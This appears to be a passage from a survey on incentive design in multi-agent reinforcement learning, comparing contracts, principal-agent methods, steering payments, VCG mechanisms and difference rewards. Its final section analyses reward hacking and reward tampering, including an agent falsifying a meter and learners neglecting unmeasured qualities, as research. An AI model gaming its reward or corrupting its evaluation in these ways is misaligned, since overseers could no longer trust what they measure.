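The proof also shows that the proposer can take all the gains from the contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, the highest total is 6 and the other agent expects 1 without a contract, so the proposer can get 5 by adding a signing fee of 2 to the transfer of 2.5, leaving the other agent with 1. Letting several agents propose contracts does not solve this problem, because Christoffersen and colleagues show that the equilibrium may then be inefficient. A designer who wants a fairer division can limit the transfers, though this may reduce the system's total value.

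One of their tests shows why transfers can be essential. Several cars reach a lane merge just before an ambulance does. Each time step of delay carries a penalty of 100 for the ambulance and only 1 for a car, so the cars should hold back. But waiting makes the cars worse off, so they would not accept an agreement that only coordinated their driving. With a contract, the ambulance can pay them to let it through.

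They trained groups of two, four and eight agents on this problem, Cleanup and three other games. Agents with contracts did better than agents that could only make gifts. In the more complex games, they also usually matched or outperformed a single controller trained to act for everybody, which has to search an enormous number of joint actions when there are eight agents. The exception was Harvest with two agents, who seldom got in each other's way and did best without any arrangement. The agents had little to negotiate, however, because the researchers wrote a suitable contract for each game, such as a payment for each piece of waste removed from the river, and the agents chose only the amount.

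### Paying for results

An employer often cannot see how hard a worker tries, only whether the job succeeded. Economists call the employer the *principal* and the worker the *agent*. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) extends this model to an MDP in which the principal offers a new contract in every state. Payments depend on outcomes and can't be negative, so the principal cannot fine the agent.

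In their example, effort costs the agent 0.8 and raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9. Success is worth about 1.56 to the principal. If the principal pays $b$ for success, the agent expects $0.9b-0.8$ with effort and $0.1b$ without, so it makes the effort when $b$ is at least 1. At $b=1$, the principal expects $0.9\times0.56=0.5$, compared with 0.16 if it pays nothing.

If the principal slightly misjudges the agent and offers 0.99, the agent stops making an effort and the principal's expected profit falls from 0.5 to 0.06. Offering 1.01 reduces that profit by less than 0.01. Ivanov and colleagues therefore suggest adding small extra payments, which they call *nudging*, whenever the principal learns from limited data.

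Now suppose the job lasts two periods, without discounting. The principal expects to earn 0.5 in each period, or 1 in total. It could earn more by threatening to offer nothing in the second period if the first one fails. The agent expects to gain 0.1 from each period in which the principal offers the contract. The threat of losing this gain lets the principal cut the first payment to 0.9, which raises its expected total to about 1.06. But after a failure, the principal would earn more by offering the usual contract than by carrying out the threat. Ivanov and colleagues look for subgame-perfect equilibria, which rule out such threats.

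With several agents, the principal recommends an action to each and calculates the smallest payments that make following the recommendation best for each agent whatever the others do, an idea from k-implementation. The method was tested on the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins on a 7-by-7 grid for 50 steps. An agent gets 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so the total is highest if each leaves the other's coins alone, but self-interested learners collect both.

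The principal paid the agents just over 30% of what they earned from the coins, which brought the total up to the level of fully cooperative agents. The researchers then fixed the principal's policy and trained new agents from scratch, and the total stayed about the same. The new agents followed the recommendations in 80% to 90% of states and seldom found anything better to do. Paying every agent a constant share of the total worked much less well for the same spending, because it paid too much in some states and too little in others.

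### Steering with payments that shrink

These methods all make specific assumptions about how the agents learn or choose. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that each agent's average regret tends to zero, so in the long run the agent does about as well as the best fixed strategy would have. Many learning algorithms have this property, but it does not determine which equilibrium they reach. For instance, two robots with different owners may both learn to stay idle even though they could move a crate together.

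Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and a mediator wants the agents to settle on a particular equilibrium, with one target action for each agent. When each agent chooses a single action per round, the mediator can pay agent $i$

- nothing if it does not play its target action;
- a small amount $\alpha$ if all agents play their target actions;
- $1+\alpha$ if it plays its target action and somebody else does not.

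If the others play their target actions, agent $i$'s target action is already a best reply, and the bonus makes it better than any alternative by at least $\alpha$. If any of them deviates, agent $i$ could gain at most 1 by switching to another action, and the larger payment outweighs that gain. The target action is therefore better by at least $\alpha$ whatever the others do.

Every round that an agent spends on another action thus adds at least $\alpha$ to its regret. If its total regret over $T$ rounds is about $\sqrt T$, it can do so in at most about $\sqrt T/\alpha$ rounds. The mediator pays $\alpha$ in ordinary rounds and about 1 more in rounds with a deviation, so its average payment is at most about

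$$\alpha+\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt T}$$

which is smallest when $\alpha=T^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, over a million rounds this allows deviations in about 3% of rounds and an average payment of 0.06. Over a hundred million rounds, the figures are 1% and 0.02. The total still grows, from about 63,000 to 2 million. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget can be enough, because some learners with low regret will return to a bad equilibrium as soon as the money runs out.

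Steering is harder in games with several moves if the mediator sees only the moves agents make, not what they would have done in other situations. To draw an agent away from a bad equilibrium without paying it in the good one, the mediator may need to reward it in a situation that rarely arises. A reward that applies in one round in a hundred must be a hundred times as large to have the same effect, so no fixed limit on the payment per round works for every game. If the limit can grow with the number of rounds, $T$, steering is possible, but deviations and the average payment are only guaranteed to shrink at a rate of order $T^{-1/8}$ or faster. At $T^{-1/8}$, halving either one takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times at $T^{-1/4}$.

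These are worst-case results. In most of the games that Zhang and colleagues tried, a limit of 8 or less was enough to bring a standard learning algorithm exactly to the target equilibrium. Their payments shrink because the target is already an equilibrium of the original game. Cooperation is not an equilibrium of a one-off prisoner's dilemma, so the price formula implies that a mediator who can only reward would have to keep paying to sustain it.

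### Taxes in a simulated economy

A government can charge people as well as pay them, but it sees only what they earn, not how productive they could be, and a tax on earnings also discourages work. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, train a planner to set income taxes while simulated workers learn how to respond. The workers gather wood and stone, trade with one another and build houses. They differ in how much they earn from building. Each wants high after-tax income and little labour, and values extra income less as it gets richer. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets a rate for each income bracket, and the workers share the revenue equally.

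The workers and the planner all use reinforcement learning. A worker's reward at each step is the change in its own satisfaction, and the planner's is the change in social welfare. Zheng and colleagues measured welfare either as an average of the workers' satisfaction that gives poorer workers more weight, or as equality multiplied by total production.

They first checked the method on a simpler economy where each of 100 workers makes a single decision. A formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the best taxes for that case, and the planner learned nearly the same ones. In the full simulation, the planner did better than the Saez formula.

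| Workers | Gain over the Saez tax in weighted satisfaction | Gain over the Saez tax in equality × production |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

The formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder led it to buy less wood and stone, which reduced the incomes of the poorer workers who sold them. The planner could account for this because it learned from the simulation's outcomes.

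The workers also learned to avoid tax by moving income from one year to another. Suppose a tax takes half of any income between 50 and 150 and nothing above or below. Someone who earns 150 every year pays 100 over two years, while someone who earns 300 in one year and nothing in the next pays 50. Moving income lowered the workers' tax under the learned schedules because the rates were highest on middle incomes. Under a schedule modelled on US federal taxes, where rates rise with income, uneven earnings save nothing, and the workers did not move income between years. The planner's taxes still produced higher welfare than the alternatives.

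Zheng and colleagues stress that their results do not apply to any real economy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of the taxes depends on the measure of welfare and on the assumption that people respond only in ways the simulation includes. Simulated workers cannot emigrate or hide their income, for example.

### When the designer and the agents learn together

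Garrido-Merchán emphasises that a learner faces an ordinary MDP only while everyone else's behaviour stays fixed. A planner that keeps changing its payments changes the agents' rewards, and the agents' responses change what the payments achieve. A planner that starts too early may conclude that an incentive is useless when the agents haven't had time to respond. Yang and colleagues mention a version of this problem, in which gifts fall to zero because of their cost before their benefits become measurable.

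One remedy is to teach the agents to respond to every possible incentive before the designer starts choosing among them. Zheng and colleagues start training without taxes or labour costs, because workers who lose money at everything they try may stop learning. They then expose the workers to highly random taxes, and only later let the planner optimise. Christoffersen and colleagues similarly have their agents play under randomly chosen contracts for the first nine-tenths of training, then freeze that play while the agents learn which contracts to propose and accept. In Harvest and Cleanup, this worked where training everything at once had failed. It did worse in a simple game about contributing to a common fund, probably because early experience in that game was already a good guide to which contracts to try.

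Ivanov and colleagues instead optimize the agent's policy and the principal's contracts in turn. The agent finds its best policy for the current contracts, the principal finds its best contracts for that policy, and they repeat. In a problem with $T$ periods, this reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium after at most $T+1$ rounds. The agent's response in the last period is correct from the first round because no later contracts can affect it. The principal can then set the right contracts for that period, which makes the agent's response in the previous period correct, and so on back to the first period. The proof requires each side to find its exact optimum every time, which learners only approximate.

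These remedies make training more stable, but agents can still misrepresent how they respond to incentives. Baumann and colleagues' planner stops rewarding cooperation once it has become a habit. The learners in their work don't take this into account, but a more farsighted learner might defect now and then to keep the rewards coming, like the buyer who refuses good offers to bring the price down.

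Learned payments can also get worse after they have worked. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs of Cleanup, the apple-picking agent learned to pay its partner for successful cleaning but not for attempts that missed the waste, then later in training began paying for misses too. The partner had stopped missing by then, so the apple-picking agent had probably forgotten the difference. A partner that learned to exploit this could have collected payments for doing nothing useful. In Escape Room, the agents kept their incentives accurate as long as they kept exploring, but exploring also led them to keep making some mistakes.

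### What happens when the payments stop

Baumann and colleagues switched their planner off after 4,000 rounds and let the learners play another 4,000. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they used Chicken and Stag Hunt. In these two games, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. In Chicken, a lone defector gets 3.5 and the cooperator 2. In Stag Hunt, a lone defector gets 2 and the cooperator 0, so cooperating is best if the other agent does the same. The table shows the final probability that both agents cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

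| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from defecting against a cooperator | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Never a planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| After 4,000 rounds with a planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After another 4,000 rounds without it | 0.5% | 54% | 99.6% |

After the planner was switched off, cooperation lasted only in Stag Hunt, the one game where it is an equilibrium without payments. There the planner had to move the learners from a bad equilibrium to a good one, which reward shaping can also do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner's payments had fallen almost to zero before the switch-off, but the learners still needed the threat of punishment to keep cooperating. The results in Chicken varied widely between runs, and the learners may still have been changing when the experiment ended.

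The planner was less reliable in Stag Hunt when it could only move rewards from one agent to the other. Average cooperation while it was active fell to 69%, and the spread between runs suggests that about seven in ten runs succeeded and the rest failed completely. Any reward taken from one agent goes to the other, so the planner cannot punish both when both defect.

The lasting cooperation in Stag Hunt is consistent with the proof that no fixed budget is enough to steer learners. The proof covers every learner with low regret, including one that returns to the bad equilibrium for no particular reason once the payments end. Baumann and colleagues' learners change their behaviour gradually and only in directions that raise their own payoff, so they stay at the good equilibrium. A designer who knows that the agents learn this way can stop paying once they reach a good equilibrium. With unfamiliar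 agents, the designer has to keep some money in reserve.

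## Truthful payments and aligned rewards compared on one problem

A problem small enough to solve by hand shows how payments and rewards differ. Two software agents each have a job to run, and each can use a shared server or wait. An agent that has the server to itself gains the full value of its job, which is 6 for agent 1 and 4 for agent 2. If both use the server, they slow each other down and each gains 1. An agent that waits gains nothing.

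| | Agent 2 uses the server | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses the server | 1 and 1 (total 2) | 6 and 0 (total 6) |
| Agent 1 waits | 0 and 4 (total 4) | 0 and 0 (total 0) |

Each agent does better by using the server, whatever the other does. Selfish agents therefore both use it, and the system value is 2 instead of 6.

### Rewards when the engineer knows the values

As in the prisoner's dilemma, potential-based shaping doesn't change the outcome, because it subtracts the same constant from all of an agent's payoffs.

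Difference rewards do change the outcome. If the default action is to wait, agent 1 earns $6-0=6$ for using the server alone and $2-4=-2$ for using it alongside agent 2. Agent 2 earns 4 alone and $2-6=-4$ alongside agent 1. Waiting always earns 0. Sharing the server is no longer an equilibrium, but two equilibria remain: agent 1 alone, worth 6, and agent 2 alone, worth 4. In the worse one, agent 1 has the more valuable job but keeps waiting because joining agent 2 would earn it $-2$.

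The agents' early behaviour determines which equilibrium they reach. Agent 1 gains from using the server when agent 2 uses it less than 75% of the time, and agent 2 gains when agent 1 uses it less than 50% of the time. If both start by choosing at random, agent 1 soon learns to use the server and agent 2 learns to wait. But if agent 2 started training earlier and already uses the server almost every time, agent 1 learns to wait.

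Occasional mistakes can help agents leave a worse equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán describes *log-linear learning*, in which one agent at a time reconsiders its action and usually picks the better one. With difference rewards, such agents spend time in each joint action in proportion to $e^{\beta G}$, where $G$ is the system value and $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the better action. With $\beta=1$, agent 1 has the server to itself 86% of the time and agent 2 has it 12% of the time. With $\beta=2$, the figures are 98% and 2%. However, more reliable agents take longer to leave the worse equilibrium, where agent 2 has the server, because they make fewer mistakes. With $\beta=5$, agent 1 joins agent 2 on the server only about once in 22,000 decisions.

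Log-linear learning favours the best outcome only under some rewards. In Garrido-Merchán's version of Stag Hunt, two agents get 4 each by cooperating and 3 each by playing safe, and an agent that cooperates alone gets 1. Log-linear learners rewarded with their own payoffs end up playing safe almost all the time. Team rewards or difference rewards would instead favour cooperation, which has the highest total payoff.

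### Charging for the server

Under VCG, the agents report their values and the designer decides who runs a job. If they report 6 and 4, agent 1 gets the server. Agent 2 could have gained 4 without agent 1, so agent 1 pays 4 and has a net gain of 2. Agent 2 pays nothing. Honest reporting is a dominant strategy, so the agents don't need to settle on one of several equilibria by trial and error.

A flat fee of 5 per use, like the tolls in the previous section, would also leave agent 1 as the server's only user. But the designer would have to know that 5 lies between the two values, whereas VCG calculates a suitable price from the reports.

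VCG requires the designer to control access to the server. Otherwise, agent 2 would gain 1 by running its job anyway, and VCG payments would not discourage this because they depend only on reports.

### When only the owners know the values

Now suppose the two programs belong to different owners. An engineer trains both with difference rewards, but has to ask the owners what their jobs are worth. Agent 2's owner claims 100, although the true value is 4.

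The engineer now calculates that agent 1 would earn $2-100=-98$ by joining agent 2 on the server. Agent 1 therefore learns to wait if agent 2 uses the server more than about 6% of the time, down from 75%. Agent 2 learns to use the server unless agent 1 uses it more than 96% of the time, up from 50%. Both equilibria still exist, but agents that start at random will now reach the one where agent 2 has the server. Log-linear learners will also favour it, because it has the higher claimed total. Agent 2's owner gets the server free, and the true system value falls from 6 to 4. Agent 1's owner can respond by claiming 1,000, and nothing in the scheme stops the claims from rising further.

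Turning the difference reward into a real charge would not solve this problem. Suppose the engineer charges agent 2 for the harm it does to agent 1, calculated with agent 1's action held fixed. Agent 1 is waiting, and would gain nothing by waiting even if agent 2 were absent. The calculated harm is therefore zero, and agent 2 still pays nothing.

VCG instead measures the harm by what agent 1 could have gained without agent 2, which is 6 from using the server. Agent 2 would therefore pay 6 for something worth 4 to it, losing 2 by lying.

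However, VCG gives an honest agent no incentive to correct another agent's lie. If agent 2 still reports 100, agent 1 could win the server by reporting 101, which would raise the true system value from 4 to 6. But agent 1 would have to pay 100, so its best reply is still to report 6. Parkes points out that, in general, Groves payments align an agent's payoff with the true system value only when the others are honest. An aligned reward must rise with the system value whatever the others do, which is a stricter condition, and the engineer can construct one only if they know the system value.

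### Reports as actions

In *On Learnable Mechanism Design*, Parkes identifies a case in which the difference reward and the VCG payoff are equal. The agents' actions are their reports, and the system value $G(\hat\theta)$ is the total from the best decision for those reports. The default action is to report nothing, written $\varnothing$. The difference reward is then

$$D_i(\hat\theta)=G(\hat\theta_i,\hat\theta_{-i})-G(\varnothing,\hat\theta_{-i})$$

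If agent 1 reports nothing, the designer gives the server to agent 2 and the total is 4. Agent 1's difference reward is therefore $6-4=2$, the same amount it keeps under VCG.

The two are equal because the designer makes a new decision whenever a report changes, so removing agent 1's report frees the server for agent 2. But when the agents choose their own actions, replacing agent 1's action with waiting leaves agent 2 waiting too. Parkes's result also requires the system value to be the sum of the agents' own values, whereas difference rewards work for any system value the engineer can calculate.

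### Are they the same formula?

Garrido-Merchán makes the broader claim that the VCG payment and the difference reward are "the same formula serving two purposes", encouraging honesty and reducing noise. Both subtract a term the agent cannot influence. But when the agents act for themselves, agent 1's difference reward for having the server to itself is 6, while VCG leaves it with 2.

The discrepancy comes from Garrido-Merchán's definitions. In his account of VCG, the other agents can reorganise once agent $i$ is removed, but in his definition of the difference reward their actions stay fixed. The discrepancy also appears in his auction of items A and B. Bidder 1's VCG payoff is 2, but taking item A away from bidder 1 and changing nothing else would reduce the total from 11 to 5, so the difference reward is 6.

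If $a^*$ is the best joint action and the default $c_i$ is for agent $i$ to be absent, the gap is

$$D_i(a^*)-\text{VCG payoff}_i=\max_{b}G(c_i,b)-G(c_i,a^*_{-i})$$

where $b$ ranges over the other agents' possible actions. The right-hand side is what the others could gain by adjusting to agent $i$'s absence, which is 4 for agent 1 on the server. It is never negative, and it is zero if the others would do the same thing anyway, as with the 100 cabs whose profits don't affect one another. Garrido-Merchán counts a correspondence as exact only if it preserves the value of every joint strategy. By that standard, this one is exact when actions are reports, but only an analogy when the agents act for themselves.

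The VCG term also would not reduce noise. It is the best value agent 2 could achieve without agent 1, which is always 4, whatever agent 2 actually does. Subtracting this constant from the system value gives agent 1 a reward that is aligned but exactly as noisy as the team reward. The difference reward removes noise because its subtracted term changes with the others' actual behaviour.

The same choice arises in training teams of language models. Li and colleagues measure a model's contribution by removing it while keeping the other models fixed. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) shows that when agents interact, an agent's contribution must depend on which others are present. On the server, agent 1 adds 6 if it arrives first, but only 2 if agent 2 is already there, because it replaces a job worth 4 with one worth 6. Its Shapley value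 is 4, halfway between its difference reward and its VCG payoff.

### Payments that are easier to learn from

If agents learn how to report by trial and error, noise in the payments matters too. Designers usually choose $h_i$, the free term in the Groves payment, to raise revenue or to keep agents willing to take part. Parkes suggests choosing it to make the payments easier to learn from.

The idea comes from work on difference rewards, where treating an agent as absent is often a poor default. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari simulated 100 people who each choose three of four music formats and are happier if their friends choose the same ones. One reward used "no formats" as the default, which the researchers describe as essentially the Groves mechanism. Another used "all four formats", which is closer to what people actually choose,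 and performed better by a factor of more than 100. The researchers blame the shortcomings of "economics-like algorithms", but the experiment compares two default actions and does not test VCG, because the simulated people have no private information to report and both rewards keep everyone else's choices fixed.

Parkes's hybrid payment, *VCG-WLU*, replaces the agent with an average one instead of removing it. (WLU stands for "wonderful life utility".) If $\bar\theta_i$ is agent $i$'s average type, the free term is

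$$h_i(\hat\theta_{-i})=\max_k\Big[v_i(k,\bar\theta_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(k,\hat\theta_j)\Big]$$

where $k$ ranges over the possible decisions. Agent $i$'s report does not affect this term, so honesty remains a dominant strategy.

Suppose each agent's value for the server is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, so the average is 5. If agent 1's value were this average instead of 6, the best total would be 5. Agent 1 therefore pays 5 under the hybrid and keeps 1, whereas it keeps 2 under VCG. Agent 2 still pays nothing.

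The hybrid payment can make participants worse off. If agent 1's value is 4.5, it wins against agent 2's value of 4, but it pays 5 and loses 0.5. Agent 2 pays 0.5 and gets nothing. Parkes shows that in an auction of one item with uniformly distributed values, agents don't lose on average if they sign up before they know their values. Against a rival with a value of 4, for example, an agent expects to gain 0.8. But an agent that already knows its value is low would rather stay out.

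The hybrid payment makes a winner's payoff less noisy. Suppose an agent with a value of 8 faces rivals whose highest value varies between 1 and 4. Its payoff varies between 4 and 7 under VCG, but is always 3 under the hybrid. A loser's payoff becomes noisier, because losers always get 0 under VCG but may have to pay an amount that depends on the other reports under the hybrid. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which payment is easier to learn from.

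Parkes compared the VCG payment, the hybrid payment and the simplest Groves payment, which sets $h_i=0$ and works like a team reward. In the auction tests, each agent could report its true value multiplied by one of six factors between 0.6 and 1.1. The agents learned which factor to use in the same way that agents learned in the seven-night bar problem.

The other tests used a bar that is open for one night. Each player privately knows how large a crowd they like, and the mechanism decides who attends. A player of type $\theta$ who attends gets $x\,e^{-x/\theta}$, where $x$ is the total attendance. This is highest when $x=\theta$. Players again chose among six ways to scale their reports.

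| Test | Random periods, then learning periods | Runs | Hybrid compared with VCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, 5 agents | 200, then 2,000 | 40 | Slightly better early in learning |
| Auction, 3 agents | 200, then 1,000 | 40 | Clearly better |
| Bar, 8 players | 200, then 1,000 | 20 | Clearly better |
| Bar, 4 players | 100, then 500 | 60 | Clearly better |

Parkes measured how close the agents came to honest reporting and how much of the possible system value they achieved. VCG and the hybrid both did better than the simplest Groves payment in all four tests. In the auctions, the hybrid and VCG charge different amounts only when the second-highest report is below the average value. With honest reports, this happens in half of auctions with three agents but only 19% of those with five, which explains why the gap between their results was smaller with five.

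These results support only a modest claim, because the differences in system value were within a few percentage points and Parkes reports no statistical tests. The agents could also choose among only six reports, and Parkes tuned their learning parameters separately for each payment. An agent that understands the rules doesn't need easier payments, because it can report its true value from the start.

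### What each approach requires

The table compares the approaches on the server problem. For the hybrid, it again assumes an average value of 5.

| Approach | Who sets the agents' goals | What is private | What the agents pay | Equilibrium and system value | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | The engineer, by adding to an existing reward | Nothing | Nothing | Both use the server: 2 | A potential for each state |
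| Team reward | The engineer | Nothing | Nothing | Either agent alone: 6 or 4 | The system value |
| Difference reward | The engineer | Nothing | Nothing | Either agent alone: 6 or 4 | The system value, and what it would have been if the agent had waited |
| VCG | The agents' owners | Each agent's value | Agent 1 pays 4 | Honest reports, agent 1 alone: 6 | Control of the server, and a way to find the best decision |
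| Hybrid (VCG-WLU) | The agents' owners | Each agent's value | Agent 1 pays 5 | Honest reports, agent 1 alone: 6 | The same as VCG, plus each agent's average value |

When the engineer sets the goals and the agents have no private information, the remaining problem is how quickly simple agents can learn good behaviour. Parkes notes that mechanism design has mostly ignored this problem.

An engineer can also tolerate slightly misaligned rewards. In *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, Wolpert and Lawson (2001) tested rewards on systems of 50 agents. Slightly misaligned rewards with less noise consistently did better than aligned ones. The engineer can measure the system value after each run and drop a reward that works badly. A designer who has to ask the agents for their values cannot check the result in this way, and self-interested agents have a reason to look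 for any lie that benefits them.

### Is reward hacking a failure of incentive compatibility?

A learner is *reward hacking* when it earns a high reward through behaviour the engineer did not want, as the bicycle rider did by circling its starting point. In Garrido-Merchán's view, a reward that agents game is a mechanism that is not incentive compatible, and everything economists know about the limits of mechanisms also applies to reward design.

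The comparison applies when the reward depends on what an agent or its owner says. The owner who claimed 100 exploited a reward that used the claim without charging for it, and VCG payments remove the incentive to misreport. The comparison also applies to the people who rate a language model's answers during training. They have their own preferences, which Garrido-Merchán notes they may misreport if they know how the engineer will combine the ratings.

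But reward hacking can happen without anyone lying. Suppose the engineer knows both values but mistakenly rewards the agents for the number of jobs running instead of the system value. Both agents then use the server, which raises the number of jobs from 1 to 2 and lowers the system value from 6 to 2. The agents have no private information, so a mechanism for eliciting honest reports can't help.

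*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition that covers this case and does not involve reports or private information. A proxy reward and the true reward are *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected total of one and lowers that of the other. For example, an engineer might give a reward of 1 whenever exactly one agent uses the server. If the agents never randomise, no change of policy that raises this proxy lowers the system value. But suppose agent 1 always uses the server and agent 2 joins it 10% of the time. The proxy then averages 0.9 and the system value 5.6. If only agent 2 uses the server instead, the proxy rises to 1 and the system value falls to 4.

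Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If agents can choose any policy, including randomised ones, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. With a finite list of policies, other unhackable proxies also exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second result by adding a mild condition on the policies. VCG avoids the problem because its goal is the sum of the agents' own values, which the agents know and can report, whereas an engineer's goal may be something that none of the agents knows.

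Skalse and colleagues also count *reward tampering*, in which an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward, as a special case of reward hacking. If agent 2 altered a meter so that its job appeared to be worth 100, this would have the same effect as a false claim. VCG would protect against this as long as agent 2 could alter only its own value. If it could also set agent 1's recorded value to zero, its payment would fall from 6 to zero.

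Another type of reward hacking resembles hidden action, such as careless driving that a dispatcher cannot see. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, only some of which the engineer measures. If $w_i$ is the true importance of quality $i$ and $r_i$ its weight in the evaluation, the agent acts as if the weight were

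$$\tilde w_i=\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i$$

for a measured quality and $(1-\lambda)w_i$ for an unmeasured one. Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the engineer's true goals.

Suppose finishing a job quickly and leaving the server in good order are equally important, but the engineer measures only speed. Let $w_i=r_i=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, and let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent then gives speed a weight of 1 and good order a weight of 0.5, so it puts 80% of its effort into speed instead of 50%, and total quality falls by 5%. With $\lambda=0.8$, speed gets 96% of the effort and total quality falls by 17%.

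Economists often use "incentive compatible" in a broader sense that covers hidden action, and in that sense Garrido-Merchán's comparison also applies here. But the remedy is different, because asking the agent whether it left the server in good order doesn't help if nobody can check the answer. The engineer has to measure more, or tie the reward to consequences such as how well the next job runs.

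Wang and Huang conclude that any agent trained under a limited evaluation will neglect what the evaluation leaves out. A single overall score can avoid this problem if it weights every quality correctly. Wang and Huang argue that it cannot, because one number cannot convey information about many qualities, but a score does not need to convey that information to give the right incentives. A team reward, for example, is a single number, and it is aligned however many things affect the system value. The practical difficulty is finding a score that accurately reflects everything that matters.

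Contracts between people have similar gaps. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) with first treating the reward model in AI training as an incomplete contract, meaning a contract that doesn't cover every situation. Law and custom fill many of these gaps for people, but a learner responds only to the reward and to whatever else its training has taught it.

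Garrido-Merchán's claim about the limits of mechanisms is also too strong. Under the simplest Groves payment, agent 2 would receive 6 when agent 1 uses the server, and the designer would have to supply that money. An engineer can give agent 2 a reward of 6 at no cost, because the reward is only a number in a training program. Impossibility results that depend on balancing a budget therefore do not limit the engineer, and neither do those that depend on voluntary participation, since a program in training cannot decline to take part.

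Payments affect only agents that already care about money. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem, however the designer describes it. A program trained only to finish its job would not give up the server to avoid a charge of 4 unless its owner had also trained it to take costs into account.
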